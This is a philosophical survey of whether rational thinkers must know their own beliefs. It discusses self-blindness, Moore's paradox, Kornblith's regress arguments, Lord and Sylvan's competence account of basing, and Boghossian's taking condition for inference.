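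George avoids Moore's sentence because people rarely assert things they don't believe. If he asserted it, his assertion would be strong evidence that he believed it was raining, and so that the second half was false. Renting an umbrella is much weaker evidence of that belief, because people also rent umbrellas when they are unsure about the weather. So we can infer little about how George would behave in general from his avoiding one absurd assertion.

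Shoemaker could reply that George has a better way to find out what he believes. At the umbrella stand, he could ask himself whether he believes it will rain and answer by considering the weather, which would save him his money. But then he would not be self-blind, because nobody else can discover what George believes just by considering the weather, and Barnett counts any distinctive method of this kind as introspection. So the argument depends on whether every rational thinker who has the concept of belief must be able to use such a method. Moore's paradox shows only that George must avoid certain assertions, which is a much weaker conclusion.

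### Three possible requirements of rationality

Many philosophers think that the paradox supports a requirement to know one's own beliefs, whatever becomes of George. Barnett distinguishes three versions. If a thinker believes that her train leaves at nine, rationality might require that:

1. she knows that she believes it;
2. she believes that she believes it, which will be true, since she does;
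3. she does not believe that she doesn't believe it.

The third requirement is the weakest, since a thinker could meet it by having no view about her own beliefs. It would still make mistakes about one's own mind different from other mistakes. A person whose whole life was an undetectable illusion could presumably have reasonable but false beliefs about almost anything, including whether she had hands. But under this requirement, she could not reasonably deny having a belief that she actually had.

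Barnett objects that Moore's paradox supports none of the three requirements. He does not rely on the objection that the first two would commit a rational thinker to an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, since other supposed requirements of rationality, such as believing whatever follows from what one already believes, are just as demanding.

The most direct argument for the third claim is that believing Moore's sentence, "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will rain", would be irrational because anyone can see that the belief would have to be false. A person who believes the sentence must believe that it will rain, which makes the second half false. Barnett questions whether it is always irrational to hold a belief that one can see would be false if one held it.

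Barnett imagines Sylvie, who knows that an oracle's predictions have always come true. Today the oracle predicts that Sylvie will not now come to believe any new conjunction (a claim of the form "A and B"). Sylvie has excellent evidence that the oracle made this prediction and that the prediction is true. Her evidence therefore supports "The oracle predicted this, and the prediction is true", which is a new conjunction and would be false if she came to believe it. Barnett thinks that she ought to believe it anyway, at least until she notices that she has. It would be foolish to take a pill that gave her the belief, but only because she can decide whether to take a pill, whereas in considering whether a claim is true she is answering a question about her evidence.

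Some readers will think that Sylvie should accept each half of Moore's sentence but refuse to join them. Barnett replies that a self-blind person could then do the same. She could believe that it will rain, and also believe that she doesn't believe it, as long as she never joined the two beliefs. She would avoid believing Moore's sentence but would still be wrong about what she believes, which the third requirement was supposed to rule out.

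A less direct argument starts from the fact that it is irrational to assert Moore's sentence. The simplest explanation seems to be that it is irrational to believe it. Barnett has another explanation. Rachael is taking an exam on which she can mark statements as true or leave them blank, with a small reward for marking a truth and a heavy penalty for marking a falsehood. One statement is that Rachael is extremely averse to risk. She believes this on strong evidence. But she also thinks that an extremely risk-averse person would leave the answer blank, so marking it true would be evidence that it is false. She can reasonably believe the statement and still have good reason not to mark it. According to Barnett, asserting Moore's sentence undermines itself in the same way.

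Barnett concludes that the familiar requirements of rationality, such as consistency, do not include self-knowledge. Anyone who thinks that rationality requires self-knowledge must add it as a further basic requirement and find another argument for it. Barnett does not claim to have shown that self-blindness is possible.

### Parrott's explanation from rationality

Parrott argues differently. He grants that self-blindness is impossible, but denies that believing something and believing that one believes it must be connected by their nature. Two properties can be distinct even though things of a certain kind cannot have one without the other. He thinks self-blindness is impossible because of what it is to be a rational subject, rather than what it is to be a belief.

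Parrott imagines discovering from his own behaviour that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. He checks the locks more often than he used to, walks quickly and keeps glancing over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he has the belief, but not that the neighbourhood is unsafe. He could attribute the belief to himself on this basis without knowing whether he would think it reasonable if he considered the matter. Ordinarily, when a rational person says what she believes, she takes herself to believe it because there are good reasons to, even if she has forgotten them. If she always learned about her beliefs from her behaviour, Parrott argues, they would be too remote from her sense of the reasons for them. She must therefore have some first-person access to her beliefs. He thinks she needs this access whether or not she ever reviews them, and that Burge overemphasises critical reflection.

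Parrott is right that a person who can only discover her beliefs from outside is in some way alienated, but it is less clear that her rationality would suffer. If she looked at the crime figures and judged that the neighbourhood was safe, her belief might change at once, however she had learned of it. She is rational in that case because her judgement about the neighbourhood affects her belief about it. The way she attributes beliefs to herself seems to play no part.

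Parrott's conclusion is also modest: a rational subject is disposed to form true beliefs about her own attitudes, but tiredness or distraction can get in the way. Even when they don't, she may fall short of knowledge. Suppose the traveller's confidence in the nine o'clock train fades so gradually that she can't tell the last moment at which she still believes in it from the moment after. At that last moment, she correctly thinks that she believes in it. But she would have thought the same a moment later, when she no longer believed in it, so she was right partly by luck. This argument, which Parrott adapts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, counts against the requirement that a rational thinker always knows what she believes, but not against the claim that she must generally be able to find out.

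Parrott's argument, like Shoemaker's about George, covers only people who can attribute beliefs to themselves. Neither argument applies to a small child who does not yet have the concept of belief.

### The reflectivists' case

The reflectivists think that self-consciousness is part of what makes human thought rational. McDowell's requirement that a rational animal respond to reasons as reasons is part of this broader view. Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, describes the idea behind a recent collection of essays on McDowell's themes as the "transformative significance" of reason in human life. On this view, people are still animals, and their capacity for free thought has its roots in their animal nature. But reason changes what believing and acting are, rather than adding a layer to a mind that otherwise works like a dog's.

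Marcus, who shares this outlook, contrasts people with sunflowers and alarm clocks. A sunflower that fails to follow the sun has gone wrong, and so has a clock that was set for seven and doesn't ring, but neither understands the standard it fails to meet. A human believer knows that she is right if her belief is true and wrong if it is false, and she holds herself to that standard. If the traveller's belief simply changed to fit the departure board, as the flower turns with the sun, it would be hard to say in what sense she had taken the board as a reason.

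An obvious worry about this claim is that it makes ordinary thinking too intellectual. Kraus (2024) reports that Matthew Boyle, himself a reflectivist, has the same worry about Christine Korsgaard's description of the human mind as "essentially reflective". Boyle's *Transparency and Reflection* instead begins with a kind of self-awareness that does not involve thinking about oneself. According to Brink's *Nonpositional Consciousness and the Form of Thinking* (2025), Boyle considers this an improvement on standard Kantian accounts, which he thinks assume the link between self-consciousness and rationality without explaining it.

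Roessler illustrates the idea in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* with an example adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre. Someone counting his cigarettes is thinking only about the cigarettes. When asked what he is doing, he immediately answers that he is counting them. It is natural to suppose that he was already aware of what he was doing. Boyle thinks belief is similar. To believe that the train leaves at nine is to treat the question of when it leaves as settled, and a person who settles a question is implicitly aware of having settled it. He holds that rational subjects can, by reflecting, turn this implicit awareness into explicit knowledge of their own minds.

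Boyle also allows that someone could deliberate competently before she had the concept of belief, since she can ask whether the train leaves at nine without asking whether to believe that it does. This concession makes his recent view easier to accept but brings him closer to the critics of reflectivism. If a young child can be rational while only implicitly aware of her beliefs, her rationality does not depend on having second-order beliefs, let alone on knowing that she has particular first-order beliefs.

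Roessler thinks the implicit awareness Boyle describes leaves him with a dilemma. If it amounts to knowing that one believes something, it seems to require the concept of belief. If it doesn't, it looks like evidence from which a person later learns what she believes, and Boyle wanted to avoid basing self-knowledge on evidence. Roessler would keep the concept of belief and say that a rational thinker's beliefs are potentially reflective, meaning that she has the capacities to state her beliefs and her reasons when asked.

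Roessler supports this with an argument about suspending judgement. When the departure board is dark and the traveller has learned that her timetable is out of date, she should conclude neither that the train leaves at nine nor that it doesn't. She should think "I don't know", rather than that the question has no answer or that no evidence exists, since the clerk at the ticket office may know. Roessler infers that a fully competent deliberator must be able to think about what she knows and how she knows it.

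This is a good reason to think that fully skilled deliberation involves some thought about oneself. It gives less support to the claim that all rational revision does, because the traveller might drop her belief and be left wondering when the train leaves. Roessler replies that competence comes in degrees. Many two-year-olds already use "I don't know" appropriately, and in his view children learn to reason and to reflect together, much as they learn to walk, with a lot of help at first. If so, there may never be a stage at which a child reasons well but cannot reflect at all. Even if the two abilities always develop together, though, the child might not use both each time she changes her mind.

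Marcus gives the most ambitious argument, since he tries to show that every inference from more than one premise involves self-consciousness. He starts from a puzzle in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts a set of premises and accepts that the conclusion follows from them, but does not draw it. Giving him more premises doesn't help. A mechanism that automatically produced belief in the conclusion wouldn't help either, because the belief would merely appear in him without his having inferred it.

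According to Marcus, the tortoise fails to put his beliefs together, and people sometimes fail in the same way. Bob is making a frittata for a supper that evening when his boss rings to say that Bob must fly to Duluth that afternoon. Furious, Bob spends another minute trying to fish a piece of eggshell out of the bowl before he realises there is no point. He had all the information he needed during that minute, but he hadn't connected it.

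To explain what connects beliefs, Marcus considers a man who has repressed the belief that his childhood was miserable. The man also believes that people with miserable childhoods should seek counselling, but he never concludes that he should. A friend might convince him, from the way he behaves, that he has the repressed belief. But his childhood still wouldn't seem miserable to him, and he couldn't reason from its having been so. He can draw the conclusion only when he can speak his own mind in saying that his childhood was miserable. Marcus infers that beliefs are together in one mind when the thinker can be conscious of them all as hers. He adds that a thinker drawing a conclusion must understand herself as the one who holds the premises, because the rule she follows applies only to a single subject. If one person believes the premises, it doesn't follow that someone else should believe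 the conclusion.

The repressed belief shows that beliefs a person cannot avow tend to be useless to her in reasoning. Bob is a harder case for Marcus. If someone had interrupted him during that minute, he could have said straight away that he was leaving in the afternoon and the supper was in the evening. He could avow both beliefs, but he hadn't connected them. He needed to consider them together, and the thought "I'll be gone before supper" is about his travel plans, not his beliefs. People may be able to avow their beliefs and reason from them for the same underlying reason, without either ability depending on the other. Kornblith would add that requiring reflection for every rational step threatens a regress.

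Marcus also restricts his claim to thinkers who see what else must be true, given what they already believe, and believe it for that reason. The claim does not cover everything that philosophers call reasoning, and he sets aside the cleverness of border collies. Someone who thinks that a collie can revise a belief for a reason could agree with him about the thinkers he describes, but the two would still disagree about whether the collie is doing the same thing as the traveller at the departure board.

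### What a necessary link would leave open

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, it would not show how rational thinkers know their own beliefs. Armstrong also thought that purposeful thinking requires self-awareness, and his inner scanner could supply it. If nothing else could supply it, a person whose scanner failed would lose both her self-knowledge and her ability to think purposefully. A rational but self-blind person would then be impossible, even though self-knowledge would still come from an ordinary causal process.

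Kind (2003) reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*. She argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness, which is only one way of getting it. Shoemaker overlooks the third-person evidence that a self-blind person has about his beliefs, and Kind thinks this evidence can explain why such a person would avoid Moore's sentence. George might therefore know what he believes, as rationality supposedly requires, and still be self-blind.

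Merlo (2025), in *Introspection as a (limiting) case of perception*, still defends a perceptual account of self-knowledge, covering what a person sees and, with some qualifications, her other passive states. Belief is a harder case, because people hold themselves answerable for what they believe. But Fricke points out that Shoemaker's arguments show at most that people have self-knowledge, and do not explain how they can be so reliable about their own beliefs without observing themselves. A defender of Burge's special entitlement therefore still needs Burge's separate argument that observation could never make a thinker's verdicts bear immediately on her own beliefs.

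## The case that responsiveness to reasons is enough

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) opposes both Shoemaker and the reflectivists. Kornblith thinks philosophers have greatly overrated what people achieve by thinking about their own minds. Tweedt (2015), in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, finds that defenders of the views Kornblith attacks all begin with something that can go wrong among a person's first-order states. Her beliefs may be inaccurate, for example, or one belief may not really be her reason for another. They then look to second-order states to fix the problem. Kornblith replies that second-order states can go wrong in the same ways. On his own view, a rational believer must be sensitive to reasons, but she need not think of them as reasons, or think about her beliefs at all.

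### A driver, a frog and a plover

Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, quotes Kornblith's example of a driver named Ben, who sets off for home believing that he can get there by turning left on Main Street. At Main Street, he sees that roadworks are blocking the route and stops believing this. Kornblith asks whether Ben's change of mind is rational only if he thinks about what he believes and about his desire for consistent beliefs, and then revises his belief in light of these thoughts. According to Blackwood (2020), in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, Shoemaker required much the same, including a second-order desire for consistency. But Ben seems able to revise his belief just by thinking about the road.

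Boghossian is not convinced, because a thought that Ben doesn't notice might still guide him. Kornblith's case is therefore stronger if he can point to creatures that respond to reasons but could not have such thoughts.

Kornblith compares a frog with a piping plover, a small shorebird. If someone rolls pellets of birdshot in front of the frog, it snaps up one after another as if they were flies. When a possible predator comes near the plover's nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the intruder away, and then flies off. But if the same person walks past the nest every day without disturbing it, the plover stops performing for that person. It performs again when someone else takes the same path. Kornblith concludes that the bird is combining what it perceives now with stored information about the past, and he counts this as reasoning.

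Boghossian thinks that the plover may simply have a more complicated built-in rule than the frog's, which is to snap whenever something fly-like appears. The plover's rule might be to feign injury whenever an intruder approaches, unless some further condition holds. To fit the bird's behaviour, that condition would have to be something like "this intruder has often passed without doing harm". No plover hatches with information about a particular intruder, so the bird has to acquire it. Its way of using such information may well be innate, but people presumably also start life with some innate ways of learning from experience.

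A better reason for caution is that many animals gradually stop reacting to a particular harmless stimulus, and this process may not involve beliefs. But the plover isn't Kornblith's only example. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, lists two others: chimpanzees that fish for termites, and three-year-olds who can talk but fail a standard test of whether they understand that beliefs can be false.

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, describe a thirsty gazelle that scans a waterhole, sees no predators, and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. The gazelle then hears a suspicious rustle in the bushes, changes its mind and runs. Melis and Monsó call this unreflective responsiveness to evidence. The gazelle treats the rustle as a reason without representing it as one. Someone who doubts that gazelles have beliefs will reject this description, but that doubt is no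 reason to deny that a believer could change her mind in this way.

### The regress of second-order beliefs

Kornblith's other main argument is that requiring reflection leads to an infinite regress. One of his targets is the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who held that a belief is justified only if the believer holds it on the basis of critical reflection. Applied to the traveller's belief about her train, the regress runs as follows:

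1. Her belief that the train leaves at nine is justified only if she justifiably believes that she has good reasons for it.
2. This second-order belief is justified only if she justifiably believes that she has good reasons for *it*.
3. That third-order belief needs a justified fourth-order belief, and so on without end.

Nobody can form all these beliefs, so no belief would be justified. The traveller can't avoid this by stopping at an unjustified second-order belief, because an unjustified belief can't help justify the first one. If she declares the second-order belief exempt, she has to explain why the belief about the train isn't exempt too.

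Kornblith gives a parallel argument about reasoning. Suppose that reasoning from one belief to another always requires a further belief that the first supports the second. This further belief must play a part in the reasoning, not merely accompany it. But then the thinker seems to need yet another belief about how the further belief supports the conclusion. Boghossian thinks that reasoning does involve taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, but he replies that another belief is needed only if this taking works as an extra premise.

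Even the argument about justification has a limited target. Chudnoff (2015), in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, distinguishes three requirements that a philosopher might have in mind:

- **Scrutiny:** the thinker has considered her belief and come to believe that she holds it for good reasons.
- **Endorsement:** she believes, for good reasons, that she has good reason for her belief, whether or not she went through any process of review.
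- **Standing:** she has good reason to believe that she holds her belief for good reasons, whether or not she actually believes this.

The regress undermines scrutiny and endorsement, because each demands an actual, well-founded second-order belief for every justified belief. It doesn't undermine standing, which doesn't require the believer to form a second-order belief. In Chudnoff's example, someone believes that there is a hand in front of her because she sees one. The fact that she believes it because she sees the hand may itself give her a good reason to think her belief is well founded. But she doesn't have to draw that conclusion, so no regress starts.

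A requirement that the thinker merely be able to reflect can also avoid a regress, depending on what she must be able to do. McDowell asks only for a general ability to step back and question one's reasons, and no regress follows from that. A stronger requirement is that, for every justified belief, she must be able to form a justified belief about its credentials. This requirement has no last step, since it applies again to each new belief. Smithies points out that human powers of reflection are limited. The traveller might manage to ask whether she has good reasons for thinking that her reasons are good, but she would soon lose track.

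The regress therefore doesn't refute McDowell's position. To argue against him, Kornblith has to rely on children and animals, which seem to have justified beliefs although they lack the general ability. Smithies agrees with Kornblith about them, and adds that the ability isn't enough for justification, because a clairvoyant who could question his hunches but never does would not be justified in believing them.

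Smithies still wants to connect justification with reflection. He proposes that a belief is justified if it would survive ideally rational reflection by a counterpart of the thinker with the same evidence and unlimited powers of reflection. The thinker herself need not be able to reflect. In *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, Kornblith imagines a world in which no creature capable of reflection ever evolved. On Smithies's view, some beliefs in that world would be justified, and their justification would be explained by a process that never took place there. Kornblith thinks reflection would merely detect whatever makes those beliefs justified. But on either view, the gazelle could have a justified belief without having any beliefs about its beliefs.

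Tweedt wonders whether Kornblith's argument undermines itself. *On Reflection* is a long reflection on how people reflect, so if reflection doesn't make beliefs more accurate, it is unclear why anyone should trust the book. But Kornblith doesn't claim that reflection never helps. He holds that it is sometimes very reliable and sometimes very unreliable, and that philosophers have to check which. His regress argument doesn't commit him to distrusting reflection either. He grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that beliefs need a second-order check, and argues that the check would then need checking too.

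### Believing for a reason as a competence

This leaves open exactly what sensitivity to reasons is. In *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, Lord and Sylvan argue that someone can base a belief on a consideration that is in fact a good reason for it, and still not believe it for a good reason. Their example is a man who wonders whether Terry took the bus to work. He knows that Terry's car is in the driveway, which is good evidence that Terry took the bus. He also believes that if Terry took the bus, the car will be in the driveway. From these two beliefs he concludes that Terry took the bus, but he mistakenly treats the argument as deductively valid. By the same rule he could infer that a cat is a dog, because dogs have four legs and so does the cat.

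The man infers from the car in the driveway that Terry took the bus. That is a good reason for his conclusion, but he relies on a good reason only by luck. Suppose Terry rides in a colleague's car on Wednesdays. On a Wednesday, the car in the driveway would not be good enough evidence that Terry took the bus, but the man would draw the same conclusion. He is sensitive to where the car is, but not to what makes its location a good reason.

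Lord and Sylvan's definition is meant to exclude such luck. In slightly simplified form, it is this:

> A thinker believes *q* for a sufficient reason *p* when her belief is sustained by her competence to revise it if *p* stops being a sufficient reason she has for believing *q*.

A sufficient reason is one that outweighs her reasons for disbelieving *q* and for suspending judgement. To have the reason, she must have some access to the fact that *p* and treat it as a reason. Lord and Sylvan first tried a definition in terms of a disposition to revise, but a disposition can have the wrong source. For example, a brain lesion might cause someone to believe one thing whenever she believed another, without her reasoning from one to the other. They therefore require a competence with good rules for forming beliefs. The man who wondered about Terry is competent only in following a bad rule.

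In the traveller's case, *q* is that her train leaves at nine, and *p* is that the timetable lists a nine o'clock departure. When she sees 9:20 on the departure board, *p* is still true but is no longer a sufficient reason to believe *q*, because the board outweighs it. When she hears that the timetable is last year's, *p* is still true but gives *q* little support. If her belief rests on a competence to revise it in such circumstances, she believes *q* for a good reason even on mornings when she meets no such evidence. Another passenger might form the same belief from the same timetable, but he would keep believing whatever he read first that day, regardless of later evidence. He would not hold the belief for a good reason, even if his train did leave at nine.

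A natural test for the competence is to ask what the traveller would do if her evidence changed. Lord and Sylvan accept this test but warn that it can mislead. In their example, an angel makes someone believe that her cat is hungry whenever its meowing is a good reason to think so. Her belief would vary with her reasons as it should, but the angel would deserve the credit.

The definition also separates a thinker's reason from her opinion about her reason. The traveller may think she is relying on the timetable when her belief really rests on her memory of last month's train. Her competence in using that memory may be what sustains the belief. She then believes for a good reason, and her belief may be well founded even though she would give a false explanation of it if asked.

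A person doesn't need a second-order belief to have the competence. Lord and Sylvan note that bright young children can reason although they may lack the concept of a reason, so treating something as a reason can't consist in believing that it is one. Hofmann compares the competence to knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is the case.

### Second-order judgements as supervisors

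Many defenders of self-knowledge think that we regulate our first-order beliefs by making second-order judgements about them. Blackwood calls this the regulative model and finds versions of it in Shoemaker, Burge and Moran. In his example, a woman believes that a mouse has moved into her house because she has found a hole in a bag of rice and what look like droppings on the shelf. She can form this belief by thinking only about the rice and the droppings. But on the regulative model, she is responsible for it only if she can also identify her reasons and judge whether they justify it. She then changes her mind if she finds a fault, and otherwise keeps the belief because she has judged it justified.

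The philosopher David Owens doubts that the inspection does anything. The woman must be aware of the hole and the droppings before she can assess them. If they are good reasons, they can persuade her that there is a mouse without her also judging that they ought to. Owens says such judgements look like "an idle wheel".

This is persuasive when she finds nothing wrong on inspection. But suppose she realises that she believed in a mouse so quickly mainly because she is afraid of mice, and that the bag could have torn on the edge of the shelf. She could not have learned about the influence of her fear from the torn bag alone. Here her judgement about herself seems to make the kind of contribution Burge has in mind.

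Blackwood's own objection is another regress, aimed partly at Burge. Burge requires judgements about one's own attitudes to be warranted and normally true, and Blackwood asks what keeps them warranted and true. If third-order judgements do, the regress begins. If second-order judgements can stay reasonable without supervision, then supervision can't be necessary for rationality in general. Burge can accept this conclusion, since his claim concerns only critical reasoning. He also traces the warrant for second-order judgements partly to capacities such as preservative memory, not to further review. Blackwood's argument is stronger against the view that every rational belief needs supervision.

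Kornblith adds that when first-order and second-order beliefs conflict, the second-order belief may be the mistaken one, and he sees no general reason to favour it. If the traveller judges that her belief about the train is only a guess, when she in fact has a good timetable, she should correct that judgement and keep her belief about the train.

Blackwood offers an alternative to supervision that draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that beliefs get their content from their relations to other beliefs. A person whose beliefs were completely chaotic would not have beliefs at all, so anyone who has them must already be fairly rational. This may explain why people's beliefs mostly fit together, but it doesn't explain how Ben corrects a particular belief when he sees the roadworks. To explain that, a defender of the first-order view needs something like Lord and Sylvan's competence.

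### Boghossian's counterexamples

Kornblith gives a simpler account, on which the plover is reasoning because it moves from one representation to another on the basis of what they represent. Boghossian objects that far too many things would then count as reasoning. An alarm system also moves between informational states on the basis of their content, as when a sensor registers an open window and the control panel registers a break-in. Similarly, when sensors in the brain and the large arteries detect a rise in carbon dioxide, the brain makes breathing deeper and more frequent without any reasoning.

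Kornblith could limit his account to transitions between beliefs. This would exclude alarms and breathing, but Boghossian's third example involves a person with beliefs. In it, the thought "I am having so much fun" always makes a habitually depressive man think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought explains why he has the second, but he has only been reminded of the second thought and hasn't inferred it from the first.

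People often reason badly, from premises that don't support their conclusions, so the fact that the depressive man's having fun is no evidence of suffering can't explain why he isn't reasoning. Boghossian concludes that the man lacks any view that his first thought supports his second. The examples show that sensitivity to content isn't enough for reasoning, but whether the missing ingredient has to be a thought about support is a separate question. On the competence account, it is something else.

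Lord and Sylvan's definition excludes the alarm and the lungs because it applies only to believers. This is satisfying only if they have a principled way to tell believers from other things, and Melis and Monsó suggest part of one. We explain why someone catches a ball by mentioning where she thinks the ball is and that she wants to catch it, but we need only physiology to explain a single muscle twitch in her arm. The breathing reflex is like the twitch in this respect, and a change of belief is like the catch. The plover is harder to classify, and Boghossian thinks it may have no beliefs at all.

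The definition also gives the right result about the depressive man. His having fun isn't a sufficient reason to believe that there is much suffering, so he can't believe it for that reason. But the definition covers only good reasons, and Boghossian wants to know what distinguishes any reasoning, good or bad, from mere association. Freddie, another of Lord and Sylvan's characters, expects a temperature of 48 degrees on 12 April because he thinks the temperature on any day is the number of the month times the number of the day. This reason is terrible, but he still holds his belief for it. If he learned that the date was the 13th, he would presumably give up 48 and expect 52. The depressive man, by contrast, would have no tendency to take back his thought about suffering if he found that he wasn't enjoying himself after all.

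Lord and Sylvan can explain the difference by saying that Freddie is competent at following a bad rule, whereas the depressive man isn't following any rule. So far, this explanation requires no second-order beliefs. Boghossian could reply by changing the example so that the man's thoughts of suffering come and go exactly as his thoughts of fun do, purely through association. His thoughts would then conform to a rule, and Lord and Sylvan would have to say that he conforms to it without following it.

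They cannot explain this difference in terms of dispositions alone, as their own example of the brain lesion shows, so they treat competence as a basic notion in epistemology. *The Place of Reasons in Epistemology* also gives competence a basic role, using it to explain what it is to have a reason and to base a belief on it properly. The competence account therefore avoids the counterexamples, but it relies on a notion that it doesn't fully explain. Boghossian can't object much to this, because his own account takes being guided by a rule as basic.

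### What the position can grant Burge

Boghossian also separates people from plovers because people are responsible for how they reason. We praise or blame them for it, whereas it would be silly to blame a plover. He thinks this is partly because people can examine and change the rules they reason by. Suppose someone has always relied on modus ponens, the rule that lets her infer *B* from *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". She might come across what she considers counterexamples, involving complicated conditionals, and resolve to stop using the unrestricted rule. She can't do this without thinking about her own reasoning.

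Smithies agrees that responsibility requires a capacity for reflection, but he argues that responsibility is more demanding than justification. Kornblith himself remarks that when a neighbour's dog gets loose and ruins his flowers, the neighbour is responsible, not the dog. The dog could still have had justified beliefs, since it may have had excellent evidence that there was a bone under the flowers.

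Someone who takes this view can agree with much of what Burge says. The woman who gives up modus ponens is reasoning critically, and so is the traveller who asks what her belief about the train rests on. Both have to make judgements about their own beliefs or reasons, and the case for responsiveness is compatible with Burge's claim that these judgements must be warranted. But Kornblith points out that people form and keep the vast majority of their beliefs without reflection, so most rational changes of mind are probably more like Ben's.

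Kornblith and Burge would still disagree about the value of critical reasoning. Burge thinks it gives people rational control over their beliefs that they could not have otherwise. Kornblith values it only to the extent that it makes their beliefs more reliable, and he cites psychological evidence that it often doesn't. But even if people usually reviewed their beliefs badly, reviewing them well could still require self-knowledge.

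## Positions in between: taking premises as support, and feelings of confidence

Kornblith's rational thinker needs only beliefs about the world, while Burge's critical reasoner also needs warranted judgements about those beliefs. A thinker could fall between the two by keeping some check on her reasoning without forming views about her own mind. Boghossian thinks that inferring requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Nicholas Shea proposes something less intellectual, a feeling about the step from premises to conclusion.

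### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what inferring is, using the example of a woman who wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. He argues that inferring takes more than one belief causing another. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, and he ends up believing that his shirt is stained. The first belief led to the second, but he didn't infer the stain from seeing Aline. Requiring a more direct cause doesn't solve the problem, because one thought can simply remind a person of another, as when a depressive man's thoughts of fun bring on thoughts of suffering.

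According to the taking condition, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The logician Gottlob Frege held a similar view, but he described the person inferring as aware of truths that justify her conclusion. Boghossian weakens this because people also infer from false premises and infer badly. Someone who expects tails after a run of heads is still reasoning, because she takes the earlier tosses to support her prediction.

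Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, gives further arguments for the taking condition. One starts from Ulf Hlobil's observation that it would be very odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference." The speaker seems to contradict herself, which is puzzling because drawing an inference isn't making a claim. The taking condition explains this, because she has treated the rain as support for her conclusion and then denied that it is. Another argument is that a person who knows the basic axioms of arithmetic can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem from them in a single step, even if the theorem follows. One can imagine a creature wired to make that leap, but a person can't make it as an inference, because she can't see that the axioms support the theorem.

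In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies replies that the condition doesn't separate inference from association. A person might take one thing to support another, and this might then trigger the conclusion by mere association. Boghossian concedes that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", but doesn't explain what that way is. The condition is therefore at most part of what makes a train of thought an inference, though it could still be a necessary part.

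### Achilles and the Tortoise

It is natural to suppose that taking is a kind of belief, such as the belief that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. The trouble with this idea goes back to Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue that appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1895. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss three statements based on a proof by Euclid:

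- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

1. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook.
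2. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, because it follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is yet another statement, (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Someone could accept the first three without seeing that D is true. Achilles asks him to grant D as well, and he does.
3. Achilles demands Z again. The Tortoise has him write down (E): if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Until he has granted E, he sees no need to grant Z.

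When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

If taking her premises to support her conclusion were one more belief to reason from, the woman choosing her shoes would be stuck in the same way. Kornblith raises this regress as an objection to accounts on which reasoning requires a belief about support.

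Boghossian replied to Kornblith that the taking need not work as an extra premise. In 2012 he had seen a difficulty with treating it as a background belief instead. A thinker bases her conclusion on a premise but not on a background belief, and basing was what he was trying to explain. By 2016 he was more hopeful, because he was willing to treat guidance by a rule as basic.

Boghossian's *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) separates two problems. The first is how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she has to infer that they do, that inference requires another taking. He answers that the most basic takings come from intuition, when it simply strikes her that whenever premises like these are true, so is the conclusion. *Inferential Seemings* defends a similar view, on which such an impression can itself be the taking. The second problem is how the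 taking leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention controls his shots, although he doesn't stop to reason from it.

Smithies thinks the player does reason from it, though too quickly to do so consciously. But at some point the player must simply act on what he thinks, or he would never hit the ball. Everyone in this dispute must allow that a thinker can make some transitions without first consulting a rule. A critic of the taking condition can then ask why the step from the rain to the wet streets shouldn't be one of them. Wright (2012) also gives up the condition. He agrees that automatic, unconscious processes couldn't satisfy it, and concludes that inference doesn't have to.

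### Whether tacit taking is self-knowledge

People rarely notice themselves taking one thing to support another. The woman just thinks of the rain and then of the streets. Boghossian says her taking is tacit. For comparison, someone with a new phone learns the rules for unlocking it and follows them deliberately. Before long she unlocks it while thinking about other things, but she still has the rules and goes back to them if the phone won't open. Boghossian adds that some rules, including those of people's language, probably guide them tacitly from the start.

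Whether this gives every reasoner some self-knowledge depends on what the taking is about. Boghossian rejects the view that the woman takes her *judging* that it rained to support her *judging* that the streets are wet, which would be a second-order belief. He does so partly because her reason for thinking that the streets are wet is the rain, not a fact about herself. She takes the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet, and she could be right about all of this without having any view about what she believes.

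He does say that in reasoning of this kind, the thinker is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from one belief to another. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that his model needs a self-awareness condition like this one, and that a better model would do without it. She thinks people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. The traveller cites the timetable, but her belief really rests on her memory of last month's train. On the tacit view, she takes that memory to support a nine o'clock departure, and this guides her inference. She might discover this by thinking harder, but she drew her conclusion without doing so. So a tacit taking can guide a thinker who is wrong about her own reasons.

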